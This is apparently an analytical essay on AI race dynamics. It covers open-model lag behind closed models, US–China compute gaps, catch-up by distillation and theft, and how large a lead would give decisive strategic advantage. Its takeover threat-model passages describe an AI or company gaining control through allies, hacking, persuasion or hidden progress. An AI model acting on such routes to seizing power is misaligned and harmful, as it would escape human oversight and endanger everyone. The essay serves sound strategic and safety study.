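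A harder test of whether open models could keep up came in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. In June, Uren (2026) argued that open models had already made the debate about restricting access to Mythos pointless, but this was premature. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, an open model released that month, and judged it "still significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models". Still, the leaders' large jump didn't lengthen the usual lag, and by the autumn an open model had caught up with the closed models of early summer. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Kimi performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which dates from June, on three new simulated networks.

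### China and the United States

The best open models are Chinese and the best closed models are American, so the lag of open models behind closed ones is also a rough measure of China's lag behind the United States. Chinese companies have closed models too, but these haven't done better than the open ones. In April 2026, Alibaba's closed Qwen 3.6 Max scored 150.2 on Epoch's index, and Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6.

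In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that China would probably match American models that year, while the United States would keep its advantage in computing power. China did not catch up, at least on Epoch's index, where DeepSeek's best model scored 146.5 in December 2025, seven points below Google's. The United States did keep its advantage in computing power. According to Bogaart and colleagues, about 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and 10% is in China. These shares are based on where the chips are located, and Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries.

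One of China's largest AI data centres, which Huawei runs at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has far less computing capacity than the largest in the United States. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images of the cooling units to work out how much heat they could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers inside could draw. They used Huawei's sales figures to estimate which chips the buildings contain. Their central estimate is equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a range from 36,000 to 141,000. The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times the capacity of the central estimate and about eight times that of the highest.

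Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will grow by about three-quarters by early 2028. The AI computing power that companies install worldwide each quarter has been doubling every nine months.

China is short of advanced chips, not buildings or electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China and 56 in the United States. That gives China more than two-fifths of America's capacity, but it has only about a seventh of America's AI computing power. American export controls limit China's access to both advanced chips and the equipment needed to make them.

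This shortage will change over the next few years but not disappear. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per unit of memory grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Chinese chips also run on software that Epoch AI describes as unstable and badly documented, so Chinese developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. A change in American policy would have a faster effect. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029.

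Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones despite having far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot released in January 2026, took about 5.8 × 10^24 calculations to train. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, took about eleven times as many and scored less than two points higher. xAI's Grok 4 took about 86 times as many as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower. The American figures are speculative, but the difference would still be large even if they were several times too high. Chips alone evidently don't secure a lead, and a follower can reach last year's level with much less computing power than the leader used.

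### How followers catch up

Reasoning models are the best recent example of how quickly a major advance spreads. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, and hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, 130 days later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes R1 as a rival to o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

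DeepSeek also published how it had used reinforcement learning to teach R1 to reason. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect for about $30 by training a small model on a number puzzle. OpenAI's secrecy had delayed its rivals by about four months, but anyone could use the idea once DeepSeek published it.

Using an idea well takes longer than copying it. If nostalgebraist is right about why Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, Anthropic needed well over a year after o1-preview to train reasoning models at a large enough scale to match OpenAI's rate of improvement. Anthropic already knew the method and had released its own reasoning model in February 2025, but it may have lacked the chips, training tasks and engineering to get the full benefit.

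Publication helps leaders as well as followers. *GLM-5.3*, from the open-model newsletter Interconnects, mentions AI researchers who were still using Z.ai's GLM-5.2 weeks after its release while working on frontier systems. They used it because it was fast and its behaviour didn't change without warning.

A follower can also train its model on a leader's answers, a method called distillation. DeepSeek did this with its own models, training smaller ones on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by its R1 model. One of the smaller models solved 73% of the problems in a difficult American mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same small model by trial and error, as it had trained R1, the model solved only 47% and the training cost more.

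Leaders try to prevent this. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A company that sells its model to millions of customers can make copying harder, but it can't hide the model's answers from rivals who pose as customers. Distillation mostly passes on what the leader's model can already do, so it brings a follower close to the leader more easily than it takes the follower past it.

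Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge that can't be found in a model's answers, including which expensive experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. In 2025, after a disappointing generation of Llama models, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in some cases for enormous sums. Its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, scored within about three points of the best model then available. Meta also had plenty of chips, so it's unclear how much the new staff contributed to its recovery, but heavy spending evidently got the company back to the front within a year.

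Theft can spread the same knowledge. In January 2026, an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese technology companies. The most valuable target is a file of model weights, because a thief who copies it gets the leader's current model and can use it for AI research at once. The file doesn't include the methods for building the next model or the chips to run millions of copies, so a follower who steals only once starts to fall behind again.

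Rivals sometimes develop the same ability independently. In a joint statement in December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both companies had gained a codebreaking ability that could give its holder a great advantage. Similar models, trained by similar methods with similar amounts of computing power, are likely to gain the same abilities at about the same time.

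The statement doesn't show how close the race was, though. The companies withheld their methods and didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether they found the same weaknesses or which of them was first. One could have been months ahead and still agreed to announce together. The statement is some evidence that neither company had this ability to itself for long, but weaker evidence that the two are equal.

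### What could widen the gaps

Unequal computing power will matter more as AI takes over research. Suppose that chips and researchers count equally, as in Cotra's calculation for Anthropic, and that one company has four times as many chips as another but the same number of staff. Progress then grows with the square root of the number of chips, so the company with more chips advances twice as fast. Once AI systems do the research, that company can also run four times as many researchers, so it advances four times as fast. Today a company with fewer chips can compete partly by hiring good people, but automation would make this less effective.

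Leaders are also publishing less. In 2023, OpenAI gave no details of GPT-4's design or training, citing competition and safety. Meta used to publish the weights of its Llama models, but it offered Muse Spark only as an online service. Secrecy can slow the whole field, as it did in Burtsev's simulations. So far, the Chinese developers have filled part of the gap by continuing to publish their models. If they stopped, followers everywhere would lose their easiest source of new methods.

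The largest change would come if leaders kept their best models to themselves. At present a follower can pay to use the leader's latest model to write code and analyse experiments, which speeds up its own research. Without access, rivals would lose this help, as well as the answers they could have used for distillation. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that some American developers have already slowed their releases because of security risks. Such delays also help a developer keep its lead.

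A leading company can also spend its earnings on more chips, as the leading bloc does in Sytsma's simulations. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed developers may be able to train their models directly on feedback from users, which developers who release their weights rarely see. In a separate article, Interconnects says open models are "in a state of perpetual catch-up" because closed ones keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

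Competition from cheaper models limits how much a leader can earn from being ahead. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5. In AISI's simulated attack, one full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Once an open model can do a task well enough, the leader has to cut its price or find customers with harder problems. It can charge a premium for each new ability only until open models catch up a few months later.

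*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes how these forces might combine. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, close to its present share, and steals the leading American company's model. China's best developer is about two months behind in the autumn of 2027. By then, the American company's AI researchers think about fifty times as fast as people, so in two months they do what would be more than eight years of thinking at human speed. The scenario is a story based on its writers' judgements, and it doesn't show how likely these events are.

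### What public scores leave out

Release dates can hide part of a leader's advantage. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. Anyone who measured OpenAI's lead in between would have compared its rivals with an older model. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the scores he uses earlier, with private models. The correction is simple:

real lag = measured lag + time the leader held its model back − time the follower held its model back

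If the leader waited seven months before releasing its model and the follower waited one, a measured lag of three months means a real lag of nine. Followers sometimes wait too, as Z.ai did when it first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios. But if American companies delay their releases further and Chinese companies don't, the measured lag will shrink even though nobody has caught up. The cryptographic discoveries make a hidden lead more plausible, since both companies made them with models that the public couldn't use.

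Scores near the top of a test can also make a developer appear to have caught up when its model is still weaker. According to Z.ai's figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, its GLM-5.3 model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. But on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. With six hours on a third test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attacks and Mythos 5 completed 247.

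So no fixed set of tests works for long. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the AI industry, divides its comparison of open and closed models into eras, each with the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

Another problem is that Raschka's 93-day lag is measured backwards, as the time since a closed model reached Kimi's present score of 337. By December, Fable 5.2 had reached 368, and nobody knows how long an open model will take to match it. If the leaders have recently sped up and the followers haven't, catching up will take longer than 93 days, but the measured lag will show this only later.

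When progress speeds up, a lag of the same number of months can mean a larger difference in ability. Lyptus Research measured the length of the hacking tasks AI models can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. The Decoder reports that this length has doubled every 9.8 months on average since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024, and that open models are about 5.7 months behind. At the older rate, a model with a 5.7-month lead could handle tasks about 1.5 times as long as its rival could, compared with twice as long at the newer rate.

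The same research suggests that more computing power also helps a model after training. When the testers let GPT-5.3 Codex generate ten million tokens (pieces of text) instead of two million, the length of task it could handle rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. A company with many more chips than its rivals could therefore get considerably better work from a model no better than theirs. Tests that give every model the same token limit would not show this advantage.

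## How large a lead would be enough to dominate?

Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how long takeoff lasts. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop. The runner-up was about 49 months behind with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb, 4 with satellites, 1 with human spaceflight, 4 with intercontinental missiles and 60 with missiles carrying several separately aimed warheads. If takeoff lasts days, a leader with a gap like these will almost certainly finish before anyone else starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or years could go either way.

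Two projects' takeoffs can overlap and still leave one far ahead. In Bostrom's example, a year-long takeoff consists of nine months to reach crossover, where the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and three more to become superintelligent. A second project that starts six months after the first reaches crossover in month 15, three months after the leader becomes superintelligent. Bostrom thought this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage and a chance to disable its rivals.

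The result depends on how he divided the year. If crossover came after three months and the fast stretch took nine, the second project would already be three months past crossover when the leader finished. The example also depends on a superintelligence being able to turn a three-month head start into control. *The polarity problem* compares power instead of capability, and argues that one AI will probably dominate if the first AI to seek power gains it quickly relative to the time before the next one appears.

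### Outproducing the rest of the world

In his contribution to Grace's post on this part of Bostrom's book, Christiano estimated that a small project with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. That would give it $10 trillion a year, compared with world output of nearly $80 trillion at the time. A thousandfold gain would give it $1 trillion, less than the world's military spending.

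The leading AI developers now include companies that spend around $100 billion a year on data centres and other equipment. A thousand times that would be close to the annual output of the whole world. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so a company with a three-month lead would be a thousand times ahead of its nearest rival if capability doubled every nine days. But a company whose AI is a thousand times as capable can't immediately make a thousand times as many cars, weapons or power stations.

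A reader of Grace's post objected that nobody needs half of world output to take control. It might be enough to overcome the armies that could resist, or to steal wealth faster than other people create it. Christiano replied that stealing works only for a project that is better at theft than the rest of the world. War also takes soldiers and equipment, so he thought AI was better suited to business than to fighting. He thought a dominant company was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to rob everyone else and get away with it. He accepted that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in an all-out conflict with a completely unprepared world, but he expected the world to be better prepared by the time human-level AI looked close.

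He also described a way for a company to gain control without stealing anything. If AI research capacity suddenly turned out to be worth far more than anyone had realised, a company could go from 0.01% of the world's resources to 90%. He thought this was unlikely, because investors would have to greatly undervalue AI until the last moment.

Economic output is a poor measure of what control requires, since armed forces use only about 2.5% of it. Military spending isn't a much better measure. The United States accounts for more than a third of the world total, and North Korea's economy is about a thousandth the size of America's. Yet the United States can't safely disarm North Korea, because North Korea might destroy a city in return. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on how AI might give someone such an advantage, argues that any route to domination has to overcome this threat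 of retaliation.

In the essay, an advantage is decisive if its holder has the ability and the political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. A country could do this without removing any foreign government.

### Thirty years ahead, at a higher speed

Kokotajlo estimated the necessary lead in years, starting with thirty years for the industrial era and scaling that down to between four months and three years for a faster AI takeoff. He supported the thirty-year figure with chess's Elo ratings, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He also wrote that in a dogfight between warplanes built thirty years apart, only a lack of ammunition would limit the newer ones.

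These comparisons favour the leader, because Germany would arrive in 1910 with its tanks, aircraft and army already built. A project that was thirty years ahead only in ideas would still have to build everything. Leads in military design have also sometimes disappeared quickly. France launched the first ocean-going ironclad warship, *Gloire*, in November 1859, and Britain, which had more industry, launched a larger one thirteen months later.

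Critics had told Kokotajlo that one project could get far enough ahead to dominate only by making more discoveries than the rest of the world combined. He answered with a simple model in which projects publish some discoveries and hoard others. Suppose the world publishes 1,000 discoveries a year, the leader makes and hoards another 10, and each of 50 rivals makes and hoards 5. The leader can use 1,010 discoveries and each rival 1,005, so the leader is ahead of every rival even though it made fewer than 1% of the discoveries.

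Kokotajlo expected hoarding ideas to work better during takeoff than it had before. Even if research went 100 times as fast, people would still leak secrets and recruit spies at roughly human speed. Investors often support AI companies through years of losses, so the leader wouldn't have to sell its best ideas to survive. England had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a single company could keep secrets better than a whole economy.

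By his own account, Kokotajlo had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a project must be thirty years' worth of discoveries ahead, at the old speed, to dominate, and it starts takeoff with three years' worth of secrets. When everyone's research becomes ten times as fast, rivals can match those secrets in about four months, and the project still has only a tenth of what it needs. Staying three years ahead would be enough, because the world would make thirty years' worth of discoveries in that time. But in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that keeping a three-year lead through such a takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead during the twentieth century.

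The correction matters less for a project that does much of the world's research itself. Kokotajlo guessed, without giving a calculation, that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. The leader can also attract the best staff and the most investment, and lobby for rules that slow its competitors.

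Kokotajlo was surprised that Christiano partly agreed with him. Christiano thought a major country could pull ahead in technology and easily win a war, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo still thought, though with less confidence, that a decisive advantage was more likely with AI than with earlier technologies. He had also begun to think more about points of no return, after which people can no longer prevent a bad outcome even if nobody controls the world yet.

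### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spaniards who conquered the Aztec and Inca empires had a great deal of help, though a reader commenting on Grace's post cited the conquests as cases where a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. Several hundred more Spaniards had joined him by the time the Aztecs drove him out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. When he besieged the city the next year, he had about 900 Spaniards and tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had never conquered. Smallpox had meanwhile killed a large part of the city's population, including the emperor.

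Francisco Pizarro had 168 men with him when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Atahualpa had just won a civil war that had broken out after the previous emperor died, probably in an epidemic. Many people who had fought against Atahualpa or resented Inca rule then helped the Spaniards. Even so, an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

Spain was thousands of years ahead of both empires in some technologies. Bostrom notes that people in Europe and Mesopotamia had wheeled vehicles by about 3500 BC, whereas people in the Americas had none until after Columbus arrived. Neither empire had horses or iron weapons. This lead let a very small Spanish force do extraordinary damage, but not win alone.

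Kokotajlo replied in the same discussion that an AI could find allies too. It might advise one side in a war between human factions and end up in charge when the war ended. This is a plausible way for a weaker party to gain control, so counting only the AI's own resources could badly underestimate the danger. But it depends on the politics of the other side. Many of Spain's allies joined because they wrongly expected to keep a privileged position afterwards, and a country that gets help from a foreign AI might be more suspicious.

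These two conquests are also famous because they succeeded. The Mapuche of southern Chile learned to fight on horseback, drove the Spaniards out of their territory around 1600 and stayed independent until the late nineteenth century. A technological lead brings less power when the other side has time to copy the technology.

### Four years with the only atomic bombs

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but for most of that time it had very few. It had 2 at the end of 1945, 9 a year later, 13 at the end of 1947 and 50 at the end of 1948. By the end of 1949, it had 170, but the Soviet Union had tested its first bomb that August.

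In May 1949, a committee of American officers under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop 133 atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. They estimated that the attack would kill 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40%. But they didn't expect it to force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe. By 1953, the United States had more than a thousand atomic bombs and could have done far more damage, but the Soviet Union had about a hundred of its own.

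Some prominent people wanted to use the monopoly anyway. According to Bostrom, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both favoured threatening or launching a first strike. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* recounts that senior military officers also argued for a preventive war, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. The essay quotes President Eisenhower's objection that "there just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

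The United States tried to use the bomb as a bargaining chip. Under the Baruch plan of 1946, it would have given up its bombs, and an international agency would have taken control of uranium mining and nuclear technology everywhere. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would have lost their vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin refused because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily have lost every vote.

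The United States' 49-month lead in atomic bombs was too short for it to impose its terms by force without consequences it considered unacceptable. This was mainly because it could only make bombs slowly, and by the time it had enough, the Soviet Union had some too. A company can copy a finished AI model onto all its chips within hours, but it will face the same problem if it needs new weapons, robots or factories.

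### Why a leader might hold back

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gives several reasons why people who could take over the world might decide not to. They may have moral rules that forbid it, however good the result. They may also be unsure what would happen next, since even successful revolutions often turn out differently from what their leaders promised.

Conspirators also have to worry about one another. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 seize power from the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of the 35 could exclude the other 15. Anyone who foresees this has a reason to defend the existing rules. Forethought points out that countries that unite to dominate the rest of the world face the same problem, but suggests they might still go ahead if they shared an ideology, or if AI helped them make binding promises not to turn on each other.

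Bostrom argued that a single AI would avoid the internal conflicts that can hold back human conspirators, because its parts would all have the same goals. It might also understand its situation better than they would, and so have less reason to hesitate. This argument assumes that the AI acts as one agent, but copies working for different owners might not.

The harm done in winning matters as well, and a larger lead reduces it. Conquering the world with atomic bombs would have killed millions of people even if it had worked. Bostrom imagined a country so far ahead that it could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone. With an even larger lead, it might persuade people in other countries to support a world government. A cautious government that would never fight a nuclear war might be willing to use either of these methods, so the lead it needs before it will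 act may be much larger than the lead it needs to win.

### From better software to physical power

The scientists who worked out how to build an atomic bomb were a small part of the Manhattan Project. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and Bostrom notes that most of them built or operated its facilities. A superintelligent AI might do the scientists' work in days, but someone would still have to build the production plants.

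According to Sytsma, building a semiconductor factory takes 2.5 to 6.5 years and building a data centre takes 1.25 to 5.5 years. New power stations and electricity lines often take years too. These figures are for human builders working under normal regulations, and AI might plan the work better and direct robots around the clock. But AI would have to speed up construction enormously for a leader to build much during a three-month lead.

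Physical testing also takes time. An AI can check a proof or a program almost at once, but someone may have to run a new engine for a thousand hours to find out whether it lasts that long. Simulations reduce the number of tests, though they are least reliable for designs unlike any that exist. Armed forces then have to learn to use a new weapon and fit it in with their other equipment.

Forethought calculated how fast a single company would have to build to outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it has the best AI to itself, acquires $1 trillion worth of factories, robots and other equipment, and then has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world owns about $400 trillion worth. If the company's equipment can build more of itself and doubles every month, the company will have $512 trillion worth after nine months. But Forethought estimated that soon after AI can do all human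 work, this kind of equipment would double only about once a year. At that rate, the company would need almost nine years, even if nobody else built anything. Forethought later added that faster doubling is more plausible if the company starts building after a software intelligence explosion, when its AI would be much better at designing the machines.

A leader could save time by using factories and armies that already exist. It could rent factories, sell its services to an army, or gain influence over a government that has both. Hacking and persuasion need no new factories. Kokotajlo's scenario of a company that gains control of its own government is more worrying than a company that builds an army, because the government already has an army. Such a company might need a lead of only months, but it would control only one country and still face all the others.

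### Could one country outgrow the others?

A country could also try to become so rich that nobody else matters. In Forethought's model, an economy's percentage growth rate rises in proportion to its size, because AI lets it turn output directly into more workers. If Y₀ is the economy's starting size and k is a constant, its size after time t is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

This is the same kind of growth as in the earlier example with r above 1, but here the larger economy is always the faster one. If two trading blocs follow this formula and don't trade with each other or copy each other's technology, the larger bloc's share of world output grows as follows:

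| Share at the start | After its output grows 10-fold | After 100-fold | After 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 58% | 84% | 98% |
| 60% | 86% | 98% | over 99% |
| 75% | 95% | over 99% | over 99% |

Even a tiny majority of world output eventually becomes overwhelming, but a bloc that starts with 51% needs about ten times as much growth to reach 98% as one that starts with 60%. A country that starts below half sees its share shrink instead. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country gained the same AI at once and the other countries traded freely with one another, those countries would form a bloc with 75% of output and leave the United States behind.

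Forethought thinks a lead in AI could take the United States alone past half of world output. Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar increase would bring America's to about 70%. China could pass half instead if it led in AI.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. The United States, for example, would have to learn to make the chip-making machines it now buys from the Dutch company ASML. Forethought imagines that suddenly ending trade might cut output to a third of its previous level in every country. But if economies were doubling every few weeks, the leader would recover within a couple of months. The leader could also threaten to cut off trade to get terms that preserved its lead.

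Forethought's main doubt is whether a country could keep its technology from spreading. A reader of its essay replied with Kokotajlo's argument that secrets leak at human speed, however fast research goes. That argument is weaker for an economy that exports its products, because customers can take a robot apart. A foreign company that also has advanced AI could then work out how to copy the robot much faster than people can today.

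A temporary lead could become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet, such as the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. Without new resources, the leader would eventually run out of improvements to make, and the others would catch up. If it had claimed most of the solar system's energy by then, the others could have equally good technology and still be far poorer. Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the unclaimed resources.

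There may be no single number of months that is enough, because the same lead can produce different outcomes. Sytsma simulated four scenarios in which the leading bloc started six months ahead. In one, technology spread quickly and the blocs returned to near equality. In another, a limited gap lasted for the full twenty years. In the other two, the leader pulled far ahead, through self-improvement in one and through deployment and investment in the other. He chose the settings to illustrate these outcomes, so the simulations can't be used to judge which scenario is likely.

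### Rivals who can take or break the lead

A company with a large lead may lose it to its own government. Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to takeoff. They might also steal a foreign project's work, or destroy the project if they couldn't steal from it.

Weaker projects could instead join forces. In his 2019 essay, Kokotajlo doubted they would manage this, because he thought AI progress depended on rare, talented people who talk face to face, and a coalition would struggle to share their work without leaks. But a coalition can pool chips, or stop selling them, more easily than it can pool expertise. If it included America's main chip suppliers, it could slow the United States considerably.

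Countries that are behind might also threaten to sabotage the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, also titled *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that builds superintelligence will either control it and be able to threaten its rivals, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals lose in both cases, so they have a reason to sabotage the project first, perhaps with cyberattacks. If the leader expects this, the threat alone may stop it from trying to build superintelligence.

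The argument for deterrence implies that a larger lead can put its holder in more danger, because other states should be willing to take more risk to stop a project as the evidence that it will soon dominate the world becomes more convincing. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends deterrence against critics by arguing that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

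Past behaviour only partly supports this. Israel bombed nuclear reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and neither country could do much in return. The United States attacked neither the Soviet nor the Chinese bomb programme, although it considered attacking China's. States have been much more willing to destroy a weak country's project than a strong one's, and the projects most likely to produce superintelligence are in the two strongest countries. Cyberattacks might change this, since they kill fewer people than bombing and the attacker can deny responsibility.

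AI projects are also harder to judge from outside than nuclear ones. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether the AI inside it has begun to improve itself, so a government might attack because of a false alarm or learn of a real breakthrough too late. Destroying the data centre wouldn't destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere. The threat of sabotage gives the leader a reason to hide its progress, spread its chips over many sites and work faster.

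If the leader still has to build factories and weapons after its software takes off, its rivals have much longer to notice and respond. But in Sytsma's simulations, a follower does far better if it responds while the gap is small than if it waits, and little it does works once the leader's AI is rapidly improving itself. Rivals therefore have the best chance of stopping a project early on, when they have the least evidence that they need to.

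## Why did modern humans replace the Neanderthals?

Of the three jumps in growth that Hanson compared, only the arrival of modern humans ended with one side almost completely replacing the other. The Neanderthals are the best documented of the groups that disappeared. They lived in Europe and western Asia for almost 400,000 years, hunted large animals, made stone tools and had brains about as big as ours. Researchers disagree about whether modern humans replaced them because of better technology, more trade, more surviving children or just continued migration.

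### Contact, overlap and interbreeding

*Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern humans had reached northwestern Europe by about 47,000 years ago and that Neanderthals disappeared around 40,000 years ago. The two groups therefore shared the continent for roughly 7,000 years, or 240 generations of 29 years, though not necessarily the same areas. In Belgium, radiocarbon dates for bone tools suggest that they never overlapped.

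*Regional impacts of climate change and its relevance to human evolution* puts the last Neanderthals in southern Iberia, perhaps 36,000 years ago, before modern humans settled there. If that is right, they lasted longest where they had no competition. But dates this late are uncertain, because a trace of modern carbon makes an old bone look younger than it is.

The two groups also had children together. Neanderthal DNA enters a family in long stretches, which break into shorter pieces with each generation, so the length of the pieces shows roughly how long ago the mixing happened. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* (Sümer, Rougier and colleagues, 2024) applies this method to people who lived at Ranis, in Germany, about 45,000 years ago. Their Neanderthal ancestors had lived 56 to 98 generations earlier, which dates the mixing to between 45,000 and 49,000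 years ago. Everyone outside Africa inherits Neanderthal DNA from this episode, and it makes up 2–3% of their ancestry today, compared with up to about 0.3% for Africans.

The surviving evidence of interbreeding is one-sided. Geneticists have data from 13 modern humans who lived in Eurasia more than 40,000 years ago. All 13 had Neanderthal ancestry, and four had a Neanderthal ancestor within the previous four to ten generations. Geneticists also have usable data from 16 Neanderthals who lived in roughly the last 10,000 years before Neanderthals disappeared, and none of them had a recent modern human ancestor. Bossoms Mesa and colleagues suggest, among other possibilities, that the children of mixed couples usually grew up in modern human groups.

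Some modern humans disappeared too. The Ranis people belonged to a population of a few hundred, and Sümer and colleagues found no trace of it in anyone who lived later.

### A small group with a better culture

In 2016, William Gilpin, Marcus Feldman and Kenichi Aoki published a model in which a small group of modern humans displaces a larger group of Neanderthals. It extends the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for species that compete for food. Wakano, Gilpin and colleagues (2018) set out the equations in *Ecocultural range-expansion scenarios for the replacement or assimilation of Neanderthals*. For the Neanderthals, the main one is

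dN₁/dt = g × N₁ × [1 − (N₁ + bN₂)/M₁]

N₁ is the number of Neanderthals, N₂ is the number of modern humans, and g is the Neanderthals' growth rate when they have plenty of room. M₁ is their carrying capacity, the number of Neanderthals the land can feed. b measures how strongly the two groups compete. If b is 1, a modern human takes as much food from the Neanderthals as another Neanderthal would, and if b is 0, the groups don't compete. Modern humans have a matching equation with their own carrying capacity, M₂.

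Suppose b is 0.5 and the land can feed 1,000 Neanderthals or 3,000 modern humans, who have better tools. At first there are 1,000 Neanderthals and 300 modern humans. The modern human population grows at 73% of its maximum rate, since it is far below its limit, while the Neanderthal population begins to shrink. Once there are 3,000 modern humans, they use as much of the Neanderthals' food as 1,500 Neanderthals would. The land can feed only 1,000, so even the last few Neanderthals can't maintain their numbers. If b is 0.25, the competition is weak enough for both groups to survive, with about 270 Neanderthals and 2,900 modern humans.

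In the 2016 model, culture and population also affect each other. A larger population produces more innovations, and better tools raise the carrying capacity, which lets the population grow. A population living alone can therefore settle into either of two stable states, one large with an advanced culture and the other small with a simple one. Two groups with equally capable brains could end up in different states through accidents of history.

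This feedback can also work against the newcomers, because a group of 300 may be too small to maintain its advanced culture. It has to grow before it loses too much of that culture, so the newcomers are more likely to win if populations grow faster than cultures change. Popular Archaeology's *Study suggests how modern humans drove Neanderthals to extinction* adds that a bigger cultural advantage lets a smaller founding group succeed. The group can be smaller still if a cultural lead also makes the newcomers stronger competitors, since their success then increases the lead.

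When Wakano and colleagues added geography to the model, modern humans could spread in two waves. The first wave was sparse and had few skilled people, and a cultural difference could then set off the second. The small population at Ranis might have been part of a first wave like this.

Both versions of the model leave out copying. *Model suggests Neanderthal extinction occurred due to human cultural superiority* (2016) asks why Neanderthals didn't adopt the better technology once its advantage was clear. Tools that combine older and newer techniques, such as those of the Châtelperronian culture in France, suggest that some may have. An earlier model by Aoki predicted such transitional cultures if Neanderthals copied modern humans. Archaeologists still dispute how much Neanderthals copied, if at all.

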